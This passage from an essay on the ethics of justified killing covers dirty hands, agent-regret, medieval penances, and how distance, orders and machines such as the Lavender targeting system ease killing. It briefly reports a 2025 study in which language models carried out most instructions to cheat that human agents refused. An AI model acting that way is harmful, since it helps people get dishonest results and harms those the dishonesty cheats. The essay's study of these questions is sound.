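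Bennett's argument also gives a reason to worry about a decider who feels no distress. His example is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that God justly torments sinners forever. Edwards wrote that the saved will feel no pity for the damned, because they will know that pity is not fitting. If people adjust their pity to match their principles, they can no longer use it to notice that a principle is bad. A machine that kills according to fixed rules would have the same weakness, unless its designers or supervisors gave it another way to discover that the rules were wrong.

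## Whether guilt is owed after a justified killing

Even if the officer was right to order the strike, the officer still has to decide what to think about having killed the couple. Philosophers often start with a simpler case, in which nobody could say that the killer chose badly. In the title essay of *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) describes the driver as sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darted out in front of him.

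Bystanders will be horrified too, but Williams thinks the driver will feel something they don't, because he is the one who killed the child. Williams calls this agent-regret. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams says we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. Such a driver might say that evening that it was an awful thing to see and that he feels for the parents. A witness could truthfully say the same, but we would think less of the driver, because having killed a child seems to make no difference to how he sees his own life. For Williams, what a person has done includes a great deal that they never intended, so someone who accepted only what he intended as his own would have to reject much of his past.

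The driver also has a different relation to the parents than a witness does. A witness who sends them money is being kind, but the driver may feel that he has to do something for them himself, even if his insurer has already paid. Perhaps nothing he could do would be adequate, and he will settle for a symbolic repair, such as going to the funeral. He can apologise without admitting fault, to tell the parents he knows he is the person who did this to them.

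Agent-regret is puzzling because it resembles self-reproach in someone who has nothing to reproach himself for. Nagel (1979) observes that, before reflection, it seems plausible that people cannot be morally assessed for what is not their fault. He therefore says that a driver who kills someone through no fault of his own will feel terrible but need not blame himself. If the driver's failure to have his brakes checked contributed to the death, he would blame himself for the death as well as the neglect, although another driver with equally bad brakes might get home without hurting anyone.

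Sussman asks whether agent-regret is rational. It seems to be, as long as it rests on the true thought "I killed her". The driver would be mistaken if he went on to think that he deserved to suffer. Agent-regret is therefore not a mild form of guilt, and Williams did not champion guilt anyway. Queloz (2022), in *A Shelter from Luck*, quotes him calling the "morality system", a set of ideas that includes guilt and blame, "a deeply rooted and still powerful misconception of life".

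### Claims that survive being outweighed

Unlike the driver, the officer chose to drop the bomb. The officer has something to feel guilty about only if some wrong remains even though the decision was right. Philosophers call this wrong a moral remainder.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams compares conflicting obligations with conflicting beliefs and desires. If I believe that my train leaves at nine and then find that it leaves at ten, I drop the first belief entirely. But if I want to go to two parties on the same night and choose one, I may still want to go to the other. Williams argues that conflicting obligations are more like conflicting desires. When a person acts on the weightier obligation, the other was still real, and the person may reasonably regret not having met it. He complains that many moral theories eliminate the outweighed obligation.

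Ruth Barcan Marcus argues in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a set of principles can be consistent even if it sometimes tells someone to do two incompatible things. Her example is a card game in which two players each turn over a card. Under the rules, black beats red and a high card beats a low one. If one player turns over a red ace and the other a black two, each wins under one of the rules. But the rules don't contradict each other, because with a lucky shuffle the whole game could pass without such a clash. Marcus concludes that people who face a moral dilemma needn't give up either principle. She thinks they should instead try to arrange their lives and institutions so that dilemmas come up less often, and that guilt gives them a motive to do so. An officer who accepted this would press for better ways to identify people in a house before the next strike.

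Williams relies on the fact that people feel regret, but a feeling can outlast any good reason for it. An example from Joel Feinberg avoids this weakness. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Nearly everyone agrees that she may do this and that she owes the owner for the furniture. The owner's right was outweighed, but it still creates a debt that doesn't depend on how she feels.

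However, the hiker doesn't seem to owe the owner any guilt. She should pay, explain and say thank you, but it would be odd if she lay awake over it. Robert Nozick suggested in 1968 that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may be left with a duty to make reparations, and he didn't call this guilt. The argument for remainders therefore shows that a justified killer may still owe the victim's family something, but a further argument is needed to show that the killer ought to feel guilty.

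### Walzer's politician

In *Political Action* (1973), the political theorist Michael Walzer begins with a candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer isn't interested if the candidate hesitates merely because the boss makes him feel unclean: "His feelings by themselves are not important." But if he hesitates because he thinks the deal is dishonest, his supporters hope he will make it, yet want him to be the sort of man who thinks it wrong.

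In Walzer's other example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war that he has always opposed. He travels to the colony's capital to negotiate and learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. His side has captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he orders the man tortured.

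Walzer's argument about him has four steps:

1. Torturing the prisoner is wrong, whatever the prisoner has done, and the bombs don't change that.
2. By taking office, the politician accepted responsibility for the people in the buildings. If he keeps his own hands clean, he may fail in that responsibility.
3. He therefore ought to give the order, and he commits a wrong by giving it.
4. A good man in his position will do more than feel bad. He will believe that he is guilty, and his belief will be true.

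Walzer contrasts the politician with St Augustine's soldier, who is saddened by killing in a just war but has done nothing wrong. The politician has committed "a moral crime". His order shows that he isn't too good for politics, and acknowledging his guilt is the only evidence he can give the public that he is good enough for it.

The steps that lead him to give the order are the most open to doubt. An absolutist, who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, would say that he should have refused. Someone who gives more weight to consequences could still ask how often torture produces the truth within 24 hours, and how high a probability "probably" means here.

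Walzer later became stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he applied the idea in 1977 to the bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely. By 2004 he thought that leaders could be justified in dirtying their hands only if the survival of the whole community was at stake. Neither the case of the hidden bombs nor that of the rocket crew would meet that test.

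### Who sets the price

Walzer then asks what a leader with dirty hands should do about it, and finds three models in earlier writers. Niccolò Machiavelli taught that a ruler must learn "how not to be good". In his view, cruelty is still bad when used well, but a ruler who succeeds wins glory, and people forget his crimes. Machiavelli never says what such a ruler thinks of himself.

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), describes a leader who knowingly gives up his soul by using violence and suffers for it from then on. Walzer admires the leader's self-awareness but distrusts his suffering. The leader says nobody can know how much he suffers for doing his duty, and Walzer agrees, because the leader alone decides how much he should suffer. Walzer suspects that he may be a hypocrite or may enjoy his pain. Even if the leader is sincere, Walzer doesn't want to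 be ruled by people who believe their souls are lost.

The third model comes from *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus about Russian revolutionaries who kill and then accept execution. They die happy because they believe their deaths atone for the killing. Walzer finds this model extreme but likes it best. It requires people to ask what penalty would fit the crime, and so to look closely at what was done. It also allows the guilt to end, which matters for people like the morally injured veterans who go on punishing themselves for years. Walzer compares the assassins to people who break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. He says that we would honour the politician for the good he did and punish him for the bad, if we could.

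He admits that almost nobody is in a position to punish, apart from a priest hearing confession. He doesn't discuss another difficulty. If officers expected to go to prison for strikes that everyone agreed they should order, they would order fewer of them. A workable penance would have to be hard on the officer without discouraging officers from doing what they ought to do. An officer might have to meet the victims' family, for example, or explain the decision publicly.

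### Can an act be right and wrong?

The philosopher Kai Nielsen called dirty hands "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". In his view, a politician who faces two evils should choose the lesser. The politician will probably feel guilty afterward, but he isn't guilty, because the order can't have been both right and wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer's claim is as paradoxical as it sounds. Walzer means that the order to torture, taken as a whole and in its circumstances, was both wrong and right. He doesn't mean that torture is normally wrong but acceptable here, or that the order was good in one way and bad in another.

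The claim is hard to defend in that form, but a more modest version avoids Nielsen's objection. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished between infringing a right, which means failing to give someone what they have a right to, and violating it, which means doing so without justification. The hiker infringes the cabin owner's right without violating it. Similarly, the politician can make the right choice among his options and still wrong the prisoner. Williams says in *Politics and Moral Character* (1978) that the victims of a necessary act can still justly complain that they have been wronged. On this reading, the politician can feel guilty towards the prisoner without thinking he should have chosen differently.

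The hiker doesn't have to feel guilty towards the cabin's owner, presumably because she can replace the furniture and because most owners would have agreed to its use if she could have asked. Neither reason applies to a man under torture or a couple killed in their bed.

### Guilt as a useful habit

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, thought we can explain the guilt without supposing that anyone has done wrong. He argued that people who calculate the consequences every time make mistakes, often in their own favour, so it is better to bring them up with simple, firm rules against things like torture and killing. Someone brought up this way will feel guilty about breaking a rule even when careful thought shows that he should break it, and Hare says he wouldn't be such a good man if he felt no guilt.

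Walzer replies that accepting Hare's explanation would destroy the habit of feeling guilty. A politician who accepts that his guilt is only useful has no reason to believe he is guilty, so the feeling should fade. This shows that Hare's account might be awkward to teach, but it could still be true. Hare could also say that people don't think about moral theory while making decisions.

Walzer has a better reply. If Hare is right, people who feel guilty after acting well are innocent, and we are encouraging them to suffer because it is useful, when we ought to be relieving them. Walzer tests this with firing squads, in which some of the men traditionally receive rifles loaded with blanks so that none of them can be sure he killed the prisoner. If the execution is just, he thinks the blanks are entirely welcome, because they spare decent men a guilt they don't deserve. But suppose one of the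 men believes the prisoner is innocent and has agreed to take part for some overriding reason. Walzer says that if the chance of a blank comforts this man, he can't have taken the prisoner's innocence seriously.

The test shows that we already distinguish between guilt we would gladly take away and guilt we think ought to stay. It doesn't prove that any guilt after a right decision ought to stay, since Hare could say that our reaction to the second man also comes from our upbringing.

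The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had another explanation, which Walzer discusses in a note. A leader who does something terrible for a good end feels guilty because he can't yet know whether it will work, and he can stop feeling guilty if it does. Walzer accepts that the leader would be relieved, but doesn't see why the leader should think himself cleared. Finding the bombs does nothing for the man who was tortured, though Walzer allows that the victims might forgive the leader when they see the result.

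### Whether regret would be enough

Perhaps a person who made the right choice should feel only regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating regret as a sign of wrongdoing, because people properly regret many things that are not wrong, such as having to punish a child by taking away privileges. It considers remorse a more moral emotion, but doubts that remorse is a reliable test for dirty hands either.

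Ordinary regret is not enough, at least after a killing, because anyone who hears about the couple can feel it. Agent-regret is a stronger candidate because it includes the thought "I killed them" and moves a person to do something for the family. But it leaves out the officer's decision to go ahead knowing that people might die, whereas the driver never weighed the child's life against anything. Whether regret is enough therefore depends on whether the dead person had a claim not to be killed, and whether the killer knowingly set that claim aside.

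### Williams on reluctance

Williams also gives a practical reason for wanting leaders who are troubled by justified killing. In *Politics and Moral Character*, he argues that only people who are reluctant to do morally disagreeable things when necessary have much chance of not doing them when unnecessary. A minister who feels no discomfort when she signs a justified order to kill is therefore less likely to hesitate over an unjustified one.

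This prediction about behaviour is plausible, but Williams offers no data to support it. Reluctance may also wear off in someone who has to overcome it every week. It can even make killing easier to justify, if a leader takes his own anguish as proof that he must have had good reasons. This is part of why Walzer is suspicious of Weber's hero.

The prediction also doesn't settle whether guilt is fitting, which depends on whether the judgement of the person who feels guilty is true. Suppose an officer orders one justified strike on her last day before retiring. She will never make another such decision, so her reluctance can't protect anyone in future. But if the people she killed had a claim on her, guilt is as fitting as it would have been on her first day. Conversely, a superstition that ghosts haunt careless commanders could make an army more careful and still be false. In the same way,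 guilt could prevent unnecessary killing even if the commander who feels it has done nothing wrong.

### An enemy, a bystander and an accident

The strike on the house killed the rocket crew as well as the couple. On the traditional view, which Walzer defends in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), soldiers on both sides may kill each other because each side threatens the other, regardless of whose cause is just. So the officer overrode no claim of the crew's by killing them, even though they were asleep. The officer may be sad about their deaths, as Augustine's soldier was, and may feel agent-regret, but guilt would be out of place.

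Jeff McMahan disputes this in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that a soldier defending people against an unjust attack, like a bodyguard, has done nothing to lose his right to life. If so, whether the officer should feel guilty about the crew depends on which side was in the right, and many soldiers will never be sure of that. A soldier who kills only enemy combatants and keeps every rule may then still have a great deal to feel guilty about.

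The couple's case is clearer. They threatened nobody, and renting a back room doesn't forfeit anyone's right to life. The officer knew that the strike would probably kill them. If the rockets at dawn would have killed many more people, the strike may have been right, but the couple's right to life was outweighed rather than forfeited. If guilt is ever fitting after a justified killing, it is fitting here. The officer's wrong is arguably less serious than the politician's, because the politician uses the prisoner's pain as a means, while the couple's deaths did not help stop the rockets.

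The officer would owe those relatives at least an admission of what happened and some compensation. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan often made condolence payments to the families of dead civilians, which they described as expressions of sympathy, not admissions of liability. Like the lorry driver's insurance, such a payment helps the family, but nobody acknowledges having overridden a claim.

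If the bomb had hit the house next door because its guidance failed, despite competent checks, that would have been a real accident. The officer would be in the lorry driver's position, and agent-regret would be the fitting response. Nagel's point about the brakes applies too. If there was time for another drone pass and the officer skipped it out of impatience, the officer should feel guilty about the impatience and any deaths the pass would have prevented.

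### The penances after Hastings

Walzer thought that almost nobody could set a penalty for dirty hands, but medieval bishops did something close to it. After the Battle of Hastings in 1066, the bishops of Normandy drew up a list of penances for the victorious army, and Ermenfrid of Sion, a papal legate, confirmed it. Duke William of Normandy claimed to be the rightful king of England, and the pope had supported his invasion. The bishops were therefore not punishing men for joining a war that the Church had condemned. For the battle itself, the list included:

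| What the man had done | His penance |
|---|---|
| Knowingly killed a man | One year for each man |
| Wounded a man, without knowing whether he died | 40 days for each man |
| Killed or wounded an unknown number | One day a week for life, at his bishop's discretion, or perpetual alms |
| Wanted to strike someone but hit nobody | Three days |
| Killed or wounded with arrows, number unknown | Three Lents |
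| Fought only for personal gain | The full penance for ordinary homicide |

That full penance was usually seven years, according to Cowdrey's *Bishop Ermenfrid of Sion and the Penitential Ordinance* (1969). A knight who knew he had killed three men and had wounded two more would owe three years and 80 days. If he had fought only for gain, and the bishops counted each death separately, he would owe 21 years for the killings alone. Another clause set three years for men who fought "as in a public war", and it isn't obvious how this fitted with the rule of one year for each man killed.

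The penances became harsher after the battle. Between Hastings and William's coronation that Christmas, a man who killed someone resisting him owed one year of penance if he was looking for food and three if he was looking for plunder. After the coronation he owed the full penance for homicide, unless the dead man had been in arms against the king.

Other churchmen of the time also treated killing in war as a lesser wrong than murder that still needed penance. *Reform and conquest* describes a short penitential attributed to Fulbert, bishop of Chartres, which puts killing in public war in its own category, separate from planned, spontaneous and attempted murder. John of Ivry, archbishop of Rouen from 1067 to 1079, issued a cruder set of penances that made no such distinctions.

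The Norman list resembles the arrangement Walzer wanted. Someone other than the killer sets the penalty, it varies with the seriousness of the act, and in most cases it ends. But the bishops may have been concerned with impurity, which a person can incur without doing wrong. Walzer quotes the fourth-century bishop Basil the Great, who distinguished killing in war from murder but advised soldiers whose hands were "unclean" to stay away from communion for three years. The Norman bishops probably had guilt in mind as well, since they gave three days' penance to a man who had touched nobody and much longer penances to men who fought for money.

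They also made the penance depend heavily on luck. Two men might swing their swords with the same intention, but if one missed and the other killed, the first would owe three days and the second a year. Nagel's principle that people are not answerable for what they can't control would rule this out. Williams would find the difference less strange, because only one of them has killed a man.

The historian E. A. Freeman doubted the document's credibility because William was reputed to have killed 2,000 Englishmen and would have owed 2,000 years of penance. Cowdrey replies that people commonly gave alms instead. He suggests that William may have settled his debt by founding Battle Abbey, although the abbey's chronicle doesn't explicitly connect the founding to his own killings. The only known manuscript has been missing since the seventeenth century. Historians usually date the document to 1070,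 but Cowdrey thinks 1067 may be more likely, since it would have been odd to wait until 1070. *Reform and conquest* finds little evidence of how Normans practised penance before John's time, beyond grand public acts by their dukes, so we can't say how many of William's soldiers fasted for the men they killed.

The archers owed about 120 days of penance, however many people their arrows had hit. A swordsman owed about three times as much for one man he knew he had killed. The bishops presumably had no better option, because an archer shooting into a crowd could not tell them whom he had killed.

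## How distance, orders and machines make killing easier to bear

An archer at Hastings often couldn't know whom he had hit, which probably made the killing easier to live with. Other things can make killing easier to bear too. The officer planning the strike on the rocket crew could turn off the drone footage and never see who dies. An analyst, a lawyer and a pilot could each do part of the job. A general could order the strike, so that the officer only has to obey, or software could pick the house.

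Each of these arrangements eases the burden in a different way. Without the footage, the officer has less to picture. Sharing the job lets each person think that someone else did the killing, and an order lets the officer think that someone else decided on it. If software picks the house, the officer may feel that nobody chose these victims. Real operations usually combine several arrangements, so experiments that change one thing at a time are useful, even though they involve no real killing.

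### Not seeing the victim

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested the effect of distance in the obedience experiments he ran at Yale in the early 1960s and collected in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). An experimenter told volunteers to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram moved him closer in four versions of the experiment, with 40 volunteers in each:

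| Where the victim was | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| In another room, protesting aloud | 62.5% |
| In the same room | 40% |
| In the same room, with the volunteer forcing his hand onto a metal plate | 30% |

Volunteers were much less likely to continue when they were in the room with the victim, though hearing him alone made almost no difference. Even so, 12 of the 40 who had to hold the man's hand down kept going to the end. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed Milgram's unpublished records and found that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to stop. It is easier to doubt the pain of a man in another room, so some of the fall from 65 to 30 per cent may have happened because more volunteers believed the shocks were real, rather than because they were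 more reluctant to hurt someone close to them.

Evidence from battlefields is weaker. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, argues that fighting from a distance gets around both the fear of being killed and the resistance to killing. As evidence of that resistance, his *Killing Made Easy* cites S.L.A. Marshall, while acknowledging criticism of Marshall's methods, and gives some hit rates. At Wissembourg in 1870, French soldiers fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open ground and hit 404 of them, or one for every 119 rounds. But frightened men shoot badly, and the French may have been trying their best to hit. Sharkey also repeats Dave Grossman's figure that 90 per cent of the 27,574 muskets collected after the Battle of Gettysburg were still loaded. But a soldier who was willing to fire would also leave a loaded musket behind if he was shot just after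 reloading.

Soldiers who fire more readily from far away may do so partly because they feel safer. Milgram's volunteers were never in danger, so his results are better evidence that distance weakens people's reluctance to hurt others.

But physical distance doesn't always hide the victim. A drone crew in Nevada can watch a man on the other side of the world for hours and then see his body, which may be part of why some drone crews suffer. An artillery crew a few miles from its target may see only map coordinates.

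### Dividing the task

In another version of Milgram's experiment, the volunteer did a minor job in the memory test while someone else, secretly working for Milgram, pressed the switch. Of 40 volunteers, 37 stayed until the end. They were right to think they had done less than the person at the switch, but they had still helped.

Firing squads divide the act of killing itself among several people, and the blanks that Walzer discusses let each man hope that he wasn't the killer. When Utah executed Ronnie Lee Gardner in 2010, only one of the five police officers who fired had a harmless round, so each had an 80 per cent chance of having fired a bullet. An experienced shooter may also notice that a blank kicks less, and some squads have used wax bullets to disguise the difference. South Carolina doesn't use blanks, and all three shooters had live ammunition at its first execution by firing squad,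 in 2025.

Even a shooter who knows he fired a bullet can take comfort in thinking that the others would have killed the prisoner anyway. Derek Parfit rejects this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference alone. Otherwise, if four people each fired a fatal shot at an innocent man, none of them would have done wrong.

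For *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo surveyed 246 employees of three prisons in the southern United States to study how staff cope with executions. Members of the execution teams justified the death penalty more, accepted less personal responsibility and dehumanised the condemned more than other staff did. Staff who supported the families of victims and prisoners showed these attitudes least. Carrying out executions may have changed people's attitudes, or people who already held these attitudes may have been more willing to join the teams.

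Splitting a killing into smaller tasks doesn't always lessen the guilt each person feels. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) begins with Claude Eatherly, a US pilot who felt immense guilt over his relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. He had flown ahead to check the weather. Paul Tibbets, who flew the plane that dropped the bomb, said for the rest of his life that he had no regrets.

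### Acting under orders

People sometimes lie that they were "only following orders" to avoid punishment, but the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have found signs that orders do change how an act feels. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016) uses people's judgements of time as an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what their actions bring about. Researchers use this measure because people judge the delay between a movement and its effect to be shorter when they move voluntarily than when something else moves their finger.

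Volunteers worked in pairs and took turns as the victim. For a small payment, one could press a key that took a little money from the other or, in some sessions, gave the other a painful shock. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second. Sometimes volunteers chose freely which key to press, and sometimes the experimenter told them. When they followed orders, they judged the delay before the tone to be longer, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone. Caspar and colleagues infer that acting under orders feels somewhat more like a passive movement.

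In *Obeying Orders Reduces Vicarious Brain Activation Towards Victims' Pain* (2020), by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers in a brain scanner gave shocks to another person, either freely or under orders. When they were obeying orders, they felt less responsible and showed less activity in brain regions that respond to other people's pain. They also rated the shocks as less painful, even though they knew the shocks were equally strong in both cases.

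The shocks were mild and the recipients had agreed to them, so the effect on killing could be larger or smaller. Some of the lost sense of responsibility is accurate, because a person told which key to press has less control over what happens. But misjudging the victim's pain is an error. If orders cause an officer to make the same error, the officer will be worse at weighing what a strike will do to people, even when free to object.

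### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The historian Christopher Browning describes in *Ordinary Men* (1992) how a unit of nearly 500 German policemen, mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, became mass killers in occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942, in the village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people who lived there. He seemed close to tears, and said any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did.

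The others had almost nothing to shield them from what they were doing. Policemen walked into the woods beside the people they were about to kill, made them lie down, and shot them at point-blank range. During the day more men asked to be excused or slipped away, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the shooters dropped out. The battalion still killed at least 1,500 people. That evening the men ate little and drank heavily, and Trapp went round telling them that the responsibility lay with higher authorities.

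The battalion's superiors then gave much of the killing to others. At Łomazy, a month later, auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting. On most later operations, the policemen forced people onto trains to the Treblinka extermination camp, where others killed them out of the battalion's sight. Browning thinks this division of labour made the work bearable, and that the deportations troubled the men far less than Józefów had. The men also became hardened, and officers later found enough volunteers for shootings. By the end, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 people and put 45,000 on trains to Treblinka.

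Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and argued that the men killed willingly because they hated Jews. He thought their distress at Józefów was mostly disgust at the gore. The dispute is hard to settle because the policemen gave their accounts to prosecutors in the 1960s, when they had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance. But both historians think that the men could have refused without severe punishment and that most did not refuse.

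Senior Nazis also looked for a method that would be easier on the killers. Himmler watched a mass shooting near Minsk in August 1941. An SS general who was there, Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, claimed after the war that he had told Himmler the shooters were finished for the rest of their lives. Himmler asked for alternatives, and SS technicians built vans that piped exhaust fumes into a sealed compartment. But the men then had to unload the bodies, and in May 1942 August Becker, who inspected the vans, reported that this was doing them great psychological harm. At the extermination camps, the SS forced Jewish prisoners to handle the bodies. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, wrote that he was relieved gas would spare his men the bloodbaths.

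The regime used gas partly because shooting distressed the killers, but also because gas killed large numbers quickly and it had already used gas on disabled patients in Germany. Mass shootings still continued. In November 1943 Battalion 101 helped the SS and police shoot about 42,000 Jews in the Lublin district, most of them in two days.

These events are strong evidence against Raghu Raman's claim that the moral burden of killing is the last guardrail against catastrophe. The men who stepped out at Józefów avoided killing, but other men killed the villagers instead. Their superiors treated distress as a staff welfare problem and eased it enough for the killing to continue. The distress of a few people can stop a massacre only if they have the power to call it off, or if so many others refuse that nobody can replace them.

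### Handing over the choice

Unlike the SS auxiliaries, a machine can take over the killing without any risk of being troubled by it. In *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004), the engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot Mary Cummings introduced the idea of a moral buffer, a device, procedure or chain of command that lets a person feel less responsible for a harm. Cummings was worried about weapons that people control through a computer. The operator sees symbols rather than people, and if the computer also recommends the target, the operator can come to feel that the computer made the decision.

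Cummings has also written about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. Cummings points out that the operators had only ten seconds to veto the system's choice. Automation bias makes an operator more likely to misidentify the target, whereas a moral buffer can make the operator feel less responsible for hitting it, even when it is the right target.

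The psychologist Kurt Gray (2015) argues in *Killer Thinking Machines Keep Human Consciences Clean* that when people see suffering, they look for one mind to hold responsible and lose interest in blaming anyone else once they find it. A machine that seemed to choose its victims could therefore also shield the people who sent it from others' blame. Politicians would have a reason to want such machines, since voters might not punish them for the machines' mistakes.

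People seem willing to treat a machine as a wrongdoer. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story about a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. The character who used it, Jarvis, was a human employee, a company or an intelligent robot. On average, people rated the act about equally wrong in all three cases. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered much more. But the participants were judging Jarvis, so their ratings of wrongness don't show whether people judge a guilty robot's owner less harshly.

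Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested something closer to that. Their 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether to rely on their own answers or on someone else's. One randomly selected answer decided whether a third person earned extra money. Some participants could delegate to another participant, and the rest to a program that made mistakes about as often as people did. The person affected said in advance how much they would add to or take from the chooser's pay in each possible case, up to 40 units, or 4 euros. On average, people gave these rewards after a wrong answer:

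| Who was available to delegate to | Chooser's own answer was wrong | Delegate's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| A machine | 8.53 | 12.96 |

Choosers gained 4.43 units, or about 44 cents, when a machine failed instead of them, a statistically significant difference. They gained no significant amount when another person failed. Feier and colleagues didn't report a direct test of whether choosers gained more from a machine's failure than from a person's, so that comparison is uncertain. Fifty-six per cent of participants delegated to the machine and 46 per cent to a person, a gap that could easily be chance.

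Feier and colleagues measured only how others treated delegators, though they write that delegators can rid themselves of guilt. They cite an earlier experiment by Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp in which people who shared a decision with a machine reported about as much guilt as people who shared it with another person.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die, so they could profit by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had to delegate the reporting to a program, about 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for it, but 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they only had to set a general goal somewhere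 between accuracy and profit.

Setting a goal let people get a dishonest result without asking for a lie. It may also have suggested that putting profit first was acceptable. In later studies, people gave written instructions to human agents or to language models. The human agents refused most instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out most of them. Explicit prohibitions made the models cheat less.

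Neither Feier and colleagues nor Köbis and colleagues studied killing. In the first experiment, the worst outcome was missing a small payment, and people who cheat for small sums through a program might still be horrified at killing through one. The results are early evidence that handing over a choice can reduce blame and make wrongdoing easier. If the effect of vague goals carries over to weapons, it should be strongest when commanders name only a class of targets, because they can then get a particular person killed without naming that person.

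### Lavender

The best-known account of people handing much of the decision to kill to a machine in war concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported for +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He wrote that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. His sources were six unnamed members of Israeli intelligence.

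One source said the people checking the list were often only a "rubber stamp". Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the source as saying they spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure it was a man. The officer in the opening example had ten minutes, thirty times as long. Abraham also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

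Another officer said that "the machine did it coldly" and that this made large numbers of strikes easier, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. In the Guardian interview that the remark comes from, he also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have meant that the machine acted as a moral buffer and spared him some of the burden, that it kept grief and revenge out of the choice, or both.

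The Israeli army disputed the report in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it doesn't use artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The army and the sources disagree about whether anyone seriously checked the targets, and outsiders can't inspect the records. The Guardian's story doesn't settle the disagreement, because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

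People approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. Even if the sources are right, it's hard to say how much of the killing resulted from the machine. The sources also described commanders who tolerated high civilian casualties, and officers under them might have approved many of the same strikes from a handwritten list.

### The argument of *Crimes of Dispassion*

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz think autonomous weapons belong to a longer history of cold, organised killing. They accept that soldiers often commit atrocities out of rage or fear. But they argue that people who defend these weapons by pointing to such crimes overlook the atrocities people commit without strong feelings, when they treat killing as calculation and classification.

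In South Africa, the British commander Herbert Kitchener organised drives against Boer guerrillas like a sporting shoot and counted a weekly "bag". In Vietnam, US commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which rewarded soldiers for killing people who might not have been enemies. One source in the US drone programme said analysts stopped using their targets' names and called each one a "selector". Barack Obama said the machinery of that programme "started becoming too easy".

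Renic and Schwarz explain what such systems do to the people inside them with three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in 1973. Authorisation lets people leave the moral decision to someone above them. Routinisation gives them fewer decisions to make, and so fewer moments when a doubt might arise. Dehumanisation makes it seem that morality doesn't apply to the victims, and it also damages the killers, who stop acting on their own values.

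Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons intensify three processes that weaken moral restraint: authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Operators defer to a machine because it seems neutral and superior, even if it has no rank. They work too quickly to notice the ambiguous cases in which they might hold back. The machine also reduces people to patterns of data, so a target has no way to show that they don't fit the pattern. But Renic and Schwarz say that using these weapons is not morally close to genocide.

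The argument is strongest on ambiguous cases. The officer's ten minutes mattered because two adults in the house didn't fit any category. But the historical examples don't show that cold systems kill more than people in direct contact with their victims would. Commanders in Vietnam wanted high body counts, and soldiers did most of that killing at close range. The massacre at Józefów happened before the battalion's superiors had done anything to distance the men from the killing.

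*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025), a later commentary on the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, adds an example from the US targeting programme Project Maven. Its operators could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Schwarz and Renic conclude that keeping a person in the process offers little protection if that person only clicks to accept.

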